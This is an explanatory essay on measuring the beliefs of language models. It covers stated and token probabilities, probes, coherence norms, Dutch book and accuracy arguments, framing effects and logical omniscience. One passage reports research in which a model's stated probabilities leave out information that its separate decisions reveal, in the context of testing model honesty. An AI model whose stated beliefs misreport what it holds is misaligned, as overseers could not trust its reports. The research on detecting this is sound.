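# Coherence norms for beliefs elicited from language models

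## What it means to elicit a belief from a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Researchers elicit beliefs from a model by asking it how likely a claim is, or by reading a number off its internal workings, and they take the result as what the model believes. The main difficulty is that the number often changes when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

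Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and it answered 3%. In a separate chat, they asked for the chance that the death toll would "reach four figures" by the same date, and it answered 10%. A toll reaches four figures exactly when it reaches 1,000, so the two questions are equivalent, meaning they have the same true answer in every possible circumstance. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, gave the higher answer to the first wording, 20% against 10% for the second, so the inconsistency isn't simply due to "four figures" sounding likelier.

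A model's answer could change with the wording of a question for several reasons. The model may hold two conflicting beliefs about the same matter. It may hold one stable belief that the measurement distorts. Or it may have no single belief to measure, and make up an answer in response to each wording. Which explanation is right matters for testing whether a model is honest. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so a test for lying must identify the belief as well as the statement. If the elicited belief changes with the tester's phrasing, the verdict may change too.

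When Filbry and colleagues put related questions in separate chats, for almost every combination of model and probability rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, the share fell to 10% for Gemini. They infer that the separate chats lack a persistent common representation. That may be right, but a model could also pass the test of equivalent questions in a single chat by copying the number it had just given.

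### How a language model produces an answer

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it, then does a further calculation on that list alone. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. The model uses the final list for the last token to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), it assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "aardvark".

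To write text, the program picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of a model asked who directed *Fight Club*, which might produce "David" and then "Fincher". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours the most likely tokens. Developers train the model beforehand in two phases. They first adjust it to give more probability to the token that came next in a huge body of text, and then adjust it further towards answers that people rate highly.

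A language model starts from the wording of a claim, split into tokens. "At least 1,000 deaths" and "four figures" enter as different tokens and produce different activations from the first layer on, so the model will treat them alike only if its computation connects the two wordings. Each new chat also starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, so Gemini had no record of having answered 3% when it answered 10%.

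Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and that text is also sampled at random. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to one case depended on which reasoning the model wrote. So even with the wording fixed, it is unclear whether to attribute a belief to the model or to one particular conversation with it.

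A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* thinks it three times as likely as not. People's credences and desires together explain what they do, but whether models have credences is disputed. A model's output probabilities resemble credences but apply to tokens rather than claims. For example, a model gives "time" a probability close to 1 after "Once upon a", but this is not evidence about any claim it might believe. Researchers have three main ways of getting from tokens to claims.

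### Three readouts

The simplest method is to ask the model for a **stated probability**. Filbry and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert predictor, give it the question, and ask for exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1 as the probability of "Yes". A program then converts the model's answer, such as "0.03", from text to a number. The model generates this answer as it does any other text, and it tends to repeat a few values. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) collected 960 stated probabilities from the open model Qwen3.8-27B and got only eight distinct values. Two of them, 0.95 and 0.05, made up 70% of the answers.

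To measure the **token probability of assent**, the researcher poses the claim as a yes-or-no question and runs the model once over the prompt to get its probabilities for how the answer would begin, without generating any text. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "yes" in its various spellings, 0.20 to "no", and 0.20 to other openings. The researcher drops the other openings and divides 0.60 by 0.80, which gives 0.75. Other versions ask "True or False?" and read the probability of "True". A related method uses the probability of the answer's own words, such as "David Fincher", instead of a word of assent.

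A **probe** is a small separate model that reads a property, such as truth, from the activations. The researcher feeds in the text, records the activations at a chosen layer, and passes that list of numbers, *h*, to the probe. In the commonest design the probe multiplies each number by a weight it has learned from labelled examples, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

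credence = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A logistic probe converts a total of 1.1 into a probability of 0.75. The training labels determine what this is the probability of, and the word "confidence" is used for at least two different probabilities. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would prove correct. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained theirs to predict whether the model would contradict itself if asked ten times.

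### Why the readouts disagree

In the clearest case, Li and colleagues put the same questions to one model, Qwen3.8-27B, and measured its credences with two readouts, its token probabilities and the probabilities it stated. For each of 160 short texts and three possible labels, they asked whether the label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. The two credences in each pair should sum to 1. On average, the token probabilities summed to about 0.74 and the stated probabilities to about 1.05. In 196 pairs, the token probabilities favored "no" for both the statement and its negation. The same underlying credences can't sum to both less than 1 and more than 1, so at least part of the error must come from the readouts.

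A token's probability depends on everything that comes before it, including text with no bearing on the claim. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average probability of the answer's words was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers by probability also changed, so simple rescaling would not reconcile the two sets of probabilities.

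Stated confidence also varies with how it is elicited, at least in small models. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models, none above 7 billion parameters, to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass when a wrong answer lost points. The highest correlation between any two formats was 0.25. Models still passed 27% of the time when they had put their confidence at 90 or more. The stated figures also barely correlated with the probe or with the agreement among sampled answers.

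The model's activations may explain this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B they encode both the confidence the model will state and its actual accuracy, but along directions at right angles to each other. A probe trained on accuracy would then not necessarily match the stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe read just before the answer was far better calibrated than the stated confidence across two families of reasoning models, though it did not catch mistakes that the models made consistently.

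Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, draws the strongest conclusion from such disagreements, arguing that measures which respond to different things in one transcript cannot all estimate a single underlying confidence. Tran tracked four signals in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B while a user pushed back on its answers. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was flat or rising. The probability of the answer's words often rose on the same turns. The probability of "True" barely moved until the user talked the model out of a correct answer, and then it fell sharply. A probe's score rose on answers that became right and also on answers that stayed wrong, though this last result did not hold up on new questions for four of the other models.

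Disagreement between these signals doesn't quite show that the model has no single belief. Two thermometers, one in the sun and one in a draught, can give different readings in a room that has one temperature. But the result does rule out treating any two of these signals as interchangeable.

In stronger models, some of the signals of belief converge. Smolin and Wilder gave models ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra 16 prompts about each case, some asking for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. The cases covered screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single inferred number per case predicted the responses well, and one stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance. For weak models it recovered much less. All 16 responses were written answers, so the finding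 doesn't show that probes or token probabilities would agree with them, but it is evidence against the view that a strong model's stated number is unrelated to its other answers.

### Why paying for honesty does not carry over

Psychologists and economists face a similar problem with people, and they have a remedy. They can offer a choice between a dollar if one thing happens and a dollar if another does, and see which bet the person takes. Or they can pay by a scoring rule. Under the Brier rule, a person who reports *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. Someone whose real credence is *p* then expects

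*p*(1 − (1 − *x*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²),

which is highest when *x* = *p*. With a credence of 0.10, reporting 0.10 earns 91.0 cents on average and reporting 0.03 earns 90.5. Shading the report costs money, so a person who wants money has a reason to be truthful.

The betting argument assumes an agent that wants the payment. A model can't receive payment, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, and it is unclear whether it would care if it could. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, add that assuming any particular set of preferences for a model is hard to justify. Pretend bets also introduce distortions. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher credence before acting when the prompt framed the action as a bet, which could reflect incoherence or something like risk aversion.

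Developers can build a scoring rule into training, so that the model gets a higher reward for better probabilities. This improves the probabilities it states, but it does so by changing what the model outputs, whereas paying a person gives them a reason to report a credence they already have. Researchers quoted by Keeling and Street note that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Yamin and colleagues compare a model's stated probabilities with decisions it makes in separate chats. If the decision helps predict the outcome even when the stated probability is known, the model had information that its stated probability didn't reflect. They found this effect on medical diagnosis tasks, though it was small in the strongest models.

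### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and repeat stability

A set of credences can be good or bad in several ways, and they come apart more easily than one might expect.

**Accuracy** is closeness to the truth. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

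**Calibration** is a match between credences and frequencies, so 30% of the claims given a credence of 0.3 should be true. If three of ten claims are true, a forecaster who gives 0.3 to all ten is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster, who gives 0.8 to the three true claims and 0.1 to the seven false ones, is worse calibrated, because all of the 0.8s came true and none of the 0.1s did. But the second forecaster's Brier score is 0.019, which is lower and therefore better. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of their three signals but the worst Brier score, because it stayed near the overall rate of correct answers, like the first forecaster's credences.

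**Coherence** means that credences agree with the axioms of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked for the probability that a stock's daily return would fall in various ranges. In one unusually bad set of answers, two neighbouring ranges got 0.4000 and 0.3833, for a total of 0.7833, but the range covering exactly those two got 0.8167. Anyone who could trade at those prices would buy a one-dollar bet on each part, sell one on the whole, and keep 3.3 cents whatever the stock did. These bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that is fair by someone's own credences but certain to lose them money. A Dutch book can be found without knowing how things turned out. Coherence also doesn't require knowledge of the world, so a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is still perfectly coherent. Coherence does require invariance, which means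 giving equivalent questions the same credence, so giving one 0.03 and the other 0.10 is incoherent.

**Repeat stability** means that a model gives the same number each time it is asked the same question in the same words. A model that answers 0.03, 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.04 in five runs lacks it. A stable model can still be incoherent, because it can return 0.03 every time to one wording of a question and 0.10 every time to another. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of their questions, and that averaging the runs removed little of its incoherence. In tests by Li and colleagues, the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293, whereas random variation between runs would have produced a difference of only about 0.006.

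The Gemini example is less secure in this respect. Filbry and colleagues report one answer to each wording, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so we can't tell from these two answers alone how much of the gap between 3% and 10% comes from the wording and how much from random sampling. Running each wording a few dozen times would let us separate the two.

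## Coherence and the demand for the same answer to equivalent questions

Even if the gap between Gemini's 3% and 10% persisted over dozens of runs, we could call it a fault only if we had a reason to think the two numbers should match. The usual reason is that credences should be coherent, and coherence requires the same answer to equivalent questions.

### From the axioms to invariance

Write P(A) for someone's credence in a claim A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three axioms:

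1. Every credence lies between 0 and 1: 0 ≤ P(A) ≤ 1.
2. A claim that is bound to be true has a credence of 1: P(A) = 1.
3. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Let A be "the conflict causes at least 1,000 deaths" and B be "the death toll reaches four figures". A can come true together with B or without B, and those two cases exclude each other, so

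P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

If A and B are equivalent, A cannot be true without B. An impossible claim has a credence of 0, so P(A and not B) = 0, and therefore P(A) = P(A and B). The same steps starting from B give P(B) = P(A and B). Therefore P(A) = P(B), as invariance requires.

One could object that the opening step already gives A the same credence as a longer equivalent, "A and B, or A and not-B". This is harmless if credences attach to states of affairs, because both claims describe the same one. If credences attach to sentences, a different derivation avoids the problem. Because A and B are equivalent, exactly one of A and not-B is true, so P(A) + P(not-B) = 1. Exactly one of B and not-B is also true, so P(B) + P(not-B) = 1. Subtracting gives P(A) = P(B).

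How many equivalent claims this covers depends on what "bound to be true" means in axiom 2. The narrowest reading includes only tautologies, which are true because of how words like "and", "or" and "not" work ("it will rain or it won't"). A wider reading includes every truth of logic, such as "if Bob is tall, then something is tall". The widest includes every necessary truth, such as "nothing is both red and green all over". The two questions about the death toll are equivalent partly because of arithmetic, so a rule about tautologies wouldn't require the same answer to both. The widest reading does, because it implies invariance across all equivalent claims.

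### The betting argument

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the first argument for coherence in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. A hypothetical forecaster would be incoherent if they had a credence of 0.40 that a new bridge will open "before July 1" and 0.45 that it will open "by the end of June", because both phrases describe the same event.

The argument assumes that someone with a credence of 0.40 in a claim should accept 40 cents as a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. So a bettor can buy the "July 1" ticket from the forecaster for 40 cents and sell the forecaster the "end of June" ticket for 45 cents.

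| The forecaster's position | Bridge opens in time | Bridge is late |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the "July 1" ticket for $0.40 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Buys the "end of June" ticket for $0.45 | +$0.55 | −$0.45 |
| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

Each trade has an expected gain of zero by the forecaster's own credences, but a forecaster who makes all of them loses 5 cents whatever happens to the bridge.

The next premise is the theorem that any breach of the axioms allows a Dutch book like this one. For instance, someone who gives 0.90 to a claim that is bound to be true will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent credences, at least with a finite number of bets. The last premise is that it's irrational to have credences that leave you open to a sure loss when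 other credences wouldn't. It follows that credences ought to be coherent.

The obvious objection is that the forecaster can refuse to bet, and most incoherent people never meet a clever bookmaker anyway. The bookmaker could also make the trades in the opposite direction and give the forecaster a sure gain of 5 cents, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a Czech book. Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people can then make sure gains too, but only incoherent people are exposed to a sure loss. Another problem is that someone may be willing to take each of two bets alone but not both together. A person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would leave them without the fare.

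Ramsey's remark that an incoherent person's choices would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered", which he thought absurd, suggests a better version of the argument. In this version, the 5 cents are only a symptom of inconsistent valuations. The two bridge tickets are worth the same because they pay out in exactly the same circumstances. The forecaster values one at 40 cents and the other at 45, and refusing to bet doesn't remove that conflict.

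This version still has trouble when nobody can see that two tickets are worth the same. Suppose someone has to put a credence on the claim that a particular 300-digit number is prime, but can't work out whether it is. If the number is prime, it is necessarily prime, so the axioms require a credence of 1. If it isn't, they require 0. A credence of 0.5 seems sensible given this ignorance, but it guarantees a Dutch book, while a wild guess of 0 or 1 might avoid one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, given idealised assumptions, incoherence is a defect in how someone evaluates options, but expresses doubt that the defect is always irrational, particularly when it comes from missing a subtle logical fact. The bridge forecaster's incoherence doesn't come from missing such a fact, since anyone who knows the calendar can see that the two tickets match.

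### How far from coherent

Some breaches are worse than others. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked:

max over bets *b* of min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated credence in claim *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the claim is true in outcome *j* and 0 if it is false. The stake *b*ᵢ is the amount the ticket on claim *i* pays, with a negative value for a bet against the claim. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and maximizing it over the possible bets gives the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. Against the bridge forecaster, the best bets put a stake of 50 cents on each ticket and guarantee a profit of 2.5 cents, so the forecaster's incoherence is 0.025.

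This figure is also the distance to the nearest coherent credences, measured by the largest change to any one credence. Moving both bridge credences to 0.425 changes each by 0.025, and no smaller change would make them equal.

To see why the two always agree, suppose some coherent credences *q* lie within a distance *d* of the stated credences *p*. Under *q*, a bet's expected profit is *b*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ), which is at most *d* per dollar staked. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it is also at most *d* per dollar staked.

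A game shows that the bettor can get that much. The bettor chooses the bets, and an opponent chooses probabilities for the outcomes to keep the bettor's expected profit low. If the bettor moves first, the opponent makes the worst outcome certain, which leaves the bettor with the guaranteed profit. If the opponent moves first, the best choice is the coherent credences closest to the stated ones. The bettor then stakes the whole dollar on the claim where the two sets of credences differ most, and the expected profit is the size of that difference. By the minimax theorem, the profit is the same whoever moves first, so the guaranteed profit equals the distance.

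The equality makes scores easy to interpret. Rounding to the nearest percentage point moves a credence by at most 0.005, so rounding alone can't push a coherent forecaster's score above 0.005. Gemini's answers of 3% and 10% score 0.035, which is more than rounding alone could produce. But the score depends on which questions the tester asks. Adding a question can raise the score but never lower it, so a forecaster who scores zero on a short list of questions may still be incoherent on a longer one.

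### The accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published an argument that needs no bets. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) now gives it, it has three premises:

- **Accuracy.** Credences are better the closer they are to the truth. The score that measures this must be continuous, and it must be strictly proper, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any others. The Brier score qualifies.
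- **Dominance.** It is irrational to keep a set of credences if another set would score better in every possible circumstance, so long as nothing beats that other set in the same way.
- **A theorem.** For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible circumstance. For a coherent set, no such rival exists.

If the bridge opens in time, the forecaster's credences of 0.40 and 0.45 incur a total Brier penalty of 0.60² + 0.55² = 0.6625, whereas giving 0.425 to both wordings would incur 0.66125. If the bridge is late, the penalties are 0.3625 and 0.36125. So 0.425 does better by 0.00125 either way. Geometrically, each pair of credences is a point in a square. The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal where the two credences are equal, and so do the only possible pairs of truth values, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Moving from a point off the diagonal to the nearest point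 on it reduces the distance to both corners.

The main objection is that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine a coin that you know has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Your credence is 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would have a lower Brier penalty however the coin lands, but adopting them means giving up the 0.7 that your evidence supports, and the same is true of every other pair that beats yours in both cases. So perhaps you should keep your original credences. But the example depends on treating the known chance of heads as no evidence about tails. The chance of tails must be 0.3, and someone who used that fact would already be coherent.

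Another worry is that different scores may lead to different repairs, with no reason to prefer one over another. This is less of a problem in the bridge example, because a logarithmic score, the other common choice, also ranks 0.425 for both wordings above the original pair whichever outcome occurs.

A deeper difficulty is that the argument compares penalties only in possible circumstances. It ignores the case in which the bridge opens by the end of June but not before July 1, because that can't happen. Someone who didn't realise this would have to consider that case too, and in it the original credences have a penalty of 0.4625 while the repaired pair has 0.51125, so the repair would no longer be better in every case. Both arguments for coherence therefore show what is wrong with giving different answers to questions that one can see are equivalent, but they provide much less reason to object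 when one can't see the equivalence.

Coherent credences can still be badly wrong, like those of the forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150%. Suppose a second bridge forecaster is just as certain of one detailed story in which the bridge opens on June 3. No set of this forecaster's bets is certain to lose, because the story could be true, and then none of them would lose. But if the bridge is late, a credence of 1 in both wordings gets a total penalty of 2, against 0.3625 for the incoherent forecaster. Making the incoherent forecaster coherent was guaranteed to reduce the penalty by only 0.00125, while learning something about the bridge could reduce it far more.

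### Kinds of equivalence

Testers can reword a question in many ways without changing its true answer. The table lists ten kinds of rewording, ordered roughly from the easiest to recognise as equivalent to the hardest. The examples about woodchucks, Mike, the job, Mary and Kennedy adapt ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021).

| Kind | One formulation | Its equivalent | What one needs to see the match |
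|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | "Will the bridge open by June 30?" | The same words in capitals | The ability to read |
| Synonyms | "The woodchuck is asleep" | "The whistle-pig is asleep" | Vocabulary |
| Order of conjuncts | "Oslo is wet and Bergen is windy" | "Bergen is windy and Oslo is wet" | How "and" works |
| Converses | "The bank is left of the church" | "The church is right of the bank" | That each relation reverses the other |
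| Translation | "Snow is white" | "La neige est blanche" | Both languages |
| Co-referring names | "Mike lives next door" | "Jack the Ripper lives next door" | The fact that Mike is Jack the Ripper |
| Complements | "You have a 40% chance of getting the job" | "You have a 60% chance of not getting it" | Subtraction |
| Boolean equivalents | "Mary is eating an ice cream" | "Mary is eating an ice cream, and John either is or isn't eating chips" | Working through "and", "or" and "not" |
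| Mathematical equivalents | "If Kennedy was shot, then Kennedy was shot" | Fermat's Last Theorem | A proof |
| Decisions with equal payoffs | A programme that saves 200 of 600 people | A programme under which 400 of the 600 die | Working out who lives and dies |

The ranking is rough because a Boolean pair can be as simple as the one about Mary or too long for anyone to check, and mathematical pairs vary just as widely. Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is above 2, took centuries to prove. It is equivalent to the remark about Kennedy only because both are true in every possible circumstance.

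Many philosophers hold that a proper name refers to the same person in every possible circumstance. On this view, if Mike is Jack the Ripper, then he is necessarily Jack the Ripper, and the widest reading of axiom 2 would require everyone to be certain of it. But finding this out takes evidence, not just reasoning, so a forecaster who lacks that evidence and gives different answers about Mike and the Ripper hasn't reasoned badly.

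To test complements, the tester usually asks about a claim and then about its negation, and checks whether the two credences sum to 1 rather than whether they match.

The demand for the same answer extends from credences to decisions with equal payoffs. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, most preferred the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman held that equivalent descriptions must lead to the same decision, a principle they called description invariance. A person can obey the axioms of probability and still violate this principle, because choices also depend on what the person wants.

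### When the wording is evidence

A person may also change their answer because they learn something from the wording. In one study, people rated beef more highly when its label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat". The two labels are logically equivalent, but the seller's choice between them may reveal something about the beef. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call formulations information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that only formulations equivalent in this stricter sense require the same response.

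In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment that shows such inferences can be sound. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

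A listener who knows this habit can work backwards. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that the die has one black side or five. After hearing "black came up three out of six times", the listener's credence in one black side should be

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70.

If the speaker had reported three white rolls instead, the listener's credence should be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 0.21. The two reports are equivalent, yet a perfectly coherent listener ends up with very different credences about the die depending on which one they hear.

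A listener can respond differently to "black came up three times out of six" and "white came up three times out of six" without breaching invariance. The two statements are equivalent, but the listener also learns which color the speaker mentioned, so the evidence differs. Coherence requires equal credences in equivalent claims on the same evidence, and a reworded question can change the evidence.

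People pick up on such hints, even without noticing. In another experiment, participants had one full glass of water and one empty glass, and had to pour water from one to the other and then put one of them on a marked square. They were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the experimenter asked for "a half-full cup".

The gap in Gemini's answers might not show incoherence, because someone who asks whether a death toll will "reach four figures" may be hinting that they expect it to. But Gemma gave the lower answer to that wording, so if both models were responding to a hint, it moved their answers in opposite directions.

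A hint can also be real and still be poor evidence for the question being asked. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths, and then asked which group was naturally more skilled. Some versions stated that girls do as well as boys, and others that boys do as well as girls. Among participants who didn't cite these sentences as influencing them, 77% chose boys after the first wording and 35% after the second. People who were better at inferring a speaker's beliefs from such sentences were also more likely to choose the group used as the standard of comparison. Participants had to pick one group, so even slight evidence could have decided their answer. But the wording is mainly evidence of what the writer assumes, which is weak evidence about children's ability when girls and boys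 are reported to perform equally well.

To rule out this explanation, a tester can choose the wording by coin toss and tell the respondent so. The choice then carries no information about the tester's views, so any remaining difference in the answers must have another explanation.

The evidence is less clear for decisions. When Sher and McKenzie had people describe the disease programmes to a committee, 81% of those who preferred the certain option described its result as lives "saved", compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording was therefore evidence of the speaker's preference. But Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether such hints explain the reversal that Tversky and Kahneman found.

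There may be no single right choice between two options. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that description invariance assumes complete preferences, that is, that for any two options a person either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. But someone might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, and have no preference between the hat and $15 without finding them exactly equal. If they take the hat under one description and the money under another, neither choice is an error.

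Credences can be imprecise in the same way. If the evidence about the bridge supports only a range from 0.40 to 0.45, a forecaster who must give one number could reasonably report either end. But that forecaster has no single fair price for a ticket, so has no reason to sell one for 40 cents while buying its equivalent for 45.

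## Why no bounded reasoner can treat all equivalent claims alike

Coherence requires a person to have the same credence in Fermat's Last Theorem as in the remark about Kennedy, even if they have never seen the proof. A bounded reasoner can spend only a finite amount of computation on a question, as is true of every person and every language model. Some bounded reasoners can be coherent about simple kinds of claim, but only in ways that make their credences useless.

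### Coherence requires logical omniscience

Axiom 2 gives every truth of logic a credence of 1, so every contradiction gets 0. If A logically implies B, then P(A) = P(A and B), which is at most P(B). Someone who is certain of some axioms must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them, however long the proof.

Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner believes every logical consequence of its beliefs and is certain of every logical truth. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, describe the same problem in the usual formal models of knowledge, where agents know all tautologies and all the consequences of what they know. *Logical Induction* (2016) traces the point about probability at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Invariance alone comes close to requiring logical omniscience. All logical truths are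 equivalent to one another, so someone who is certain that it will rain or it won't, and gives equivalent claims the same credence, is certain of all of them.

Real reasoners fall far short of this. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. Mathematicians had been unable to prove it since 1859. If the hypothesis follows from axioms they already accepted, coherence required all of them to be certain of it the whole time.

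People also get much shorter deductions wrong. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, discuss a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, Anne is looking at George, Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Over 80% of people answer incorrectly, mostly by saying that it's impossible to tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her.

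### A number that might be prime

The claim "1,022,117 is prime" is false because 1,022,117 = 1009 × 1013, so coherence requires a credence of 0 in it, just as it does for "2 + 2 = 5".

Someone who hasn't factored 1,022,117 can still estimate how likely it is to be prime. Around a large number *N*, about one whole number in ln *N* is prime. The natural logarithm of 1,022,117 is about 13.8, so a credence of about 7% looks reasonable. Then the person notices that the number is odd. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and those include every prime above 2, so the credence should double to 14%. The person then finds that 3, 5 and 7 don't divide the number either. Ruling out these divisors multiplies the credence by 3/2, 5/4 and 7/6, which brings it to 32%.

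Each of these steps is good reasoning, but each moves the credence further from the 0 that coherence requires. If the person keeps testing primes in order, the first 168 fail to divide the number. The credence drops to 0 only at the 169th, 1009, which does divide it. Someone who gave 7% to every number in this region without testing any of them would be well calibrated but incoherent about each one.

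A computer can do 169 divisions in an instant, and it can test much larger numbers for primality by cleverer methods. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) contrasts this with factoring, for which nobody knew a fast general method on an ordinary computer. The essay uses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can work out whether 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Most of them would struggle if asked for the prime factors of 1591, though the two answers have the same content, because they would have to find the factors themselves instead of checking a given pair.

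### The satisfiability proof

A general proof also relies on the gap between checking and finding. It uses formulas built from letters with "and", "or" and "not". An assignment makes each letter true or false, and a formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true. For example, "(A or B) and not-B" is satisfiable, because it is true when A is true and B is false. No assignment makes "(A or B) and (not-A or B) and not-B" true, so it is not satisfiable. Checking one assignment is easy, but a formula with *n* letters has 2ⁿ assignments, which may be far too many to try.

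Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP.

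Suppose a credence function P(·) over these formulas has three properties:

- It is **coherent**.
- It is **open-minded**, so every satisfiable formula gets a credence above 0.
- It is **fast**, so a program can compute the exact credence in any formula in polynomial time.

If a function P had all three properties, computing P(F) would be a fast way to tell whether a formula F is satisfiable. If no assignment makes F true, then not-F is a tautology with a credence of 1, so P(F) = 0. If some assignment makes F true, then P(F) is above 0, because the function is open-minded. So if such a function existed, P would equal NP. *A logic for reasoning about upper probabilities* shows that reasoning about a related measure of likelihood is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP. The proof uses the same observation, that F is satisfiable exactly when the statement "the likelihood of F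 is above 0" is satisfiable.

The proof needs only part of coherence. Any invariant function gives every contradiction the same credence, which need not be zero. If no satisfiable formula gets that credence, comparing a formula's credence with a known contradiction's still decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

### Coherent functions that are cheap and useless

A reasoner that gives up any one of the three properties avoids the difficulty. For example, assigning a credence of 0.5 to every formula is invariant, open-minded and as fast as possible, but it isn't coherent, because it gives "A or not-A" a credence of 0.5 instead of 1.

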